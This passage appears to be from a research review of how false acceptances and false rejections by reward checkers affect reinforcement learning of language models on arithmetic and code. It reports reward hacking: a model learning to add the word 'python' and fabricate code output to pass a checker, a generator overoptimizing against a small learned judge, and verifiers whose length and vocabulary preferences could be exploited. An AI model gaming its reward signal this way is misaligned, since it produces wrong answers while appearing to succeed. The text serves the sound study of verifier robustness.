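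Wrong acceptances had much worse effects. A checker that accepted answers close to the right one was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from and stopped improving.

When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. A checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" did less damage because the model could add the word and still do the arithmetic correctly. Accuracy in that case levelled off at 64.3%.

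The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides only stopped progress early. The second checker made more errors, but they didn't push the answers away from the truth in one direction.

Wrong rejections cause less of the damage because a model can often find another correct answer that the checker accepts. Still, in a mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, correcting a checker's wrong rejections raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. If a checker rejects every correct answer in a subject, the model stops improving in that subject.

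The evidence from code is less clear. Plesner and colleagues replaced the test run with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one also accepted more failures. The generator trained with the 30-billion-parameter judge reached a score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, the generator's score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. This looks like overoptimization, but there was only one run per judge, and the judges differed in more than how often they accepted failures. Plesner and colleagues draw no general conclusion about whether accepting failures is worse than rejecting passes.

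*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that wrong acceptances can be almost harmless. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding it with either the original tests (about three per task) or the extra tests from MBPP+ (roughly 100 per task). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the generator trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points better, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

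About half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra tests contained real bugs. The model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before training, and their share did not grow over 400 training steps.

The result probably differs from the arithmetic experiment because some errors can be exploited more widely than others. The word "python" earns a reward on every question, so the model quickly learns to use it. A missing unit test usually lets one mistake earn a reward on one task, and learning that mistake helps little on the next task. Zhang's models were also small, and the tasks and training were short. A larger model could learn a more general trick, such as copying the expected outputs from visible tests.

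A learned verifier is closer to the checker that rewards a keyword, because it rewards the same features on every task. For example, CodeScaler appears to give higher scores for length and technical vocabulary, which a generator could exploit on any problem. The trivial tests that Nunez and Najafirad warn about carry a similar risk, since a test that accepts every program can be used on any task.

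µCode has a partial defence, because trusted tests label the generator's new programs in every round before the verifier trains again. A wrong program that became a target in the first round is then a labelled failure in the second. Two rounds allow little time for such corrections. In the arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to let a stalled model keep improving, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step.
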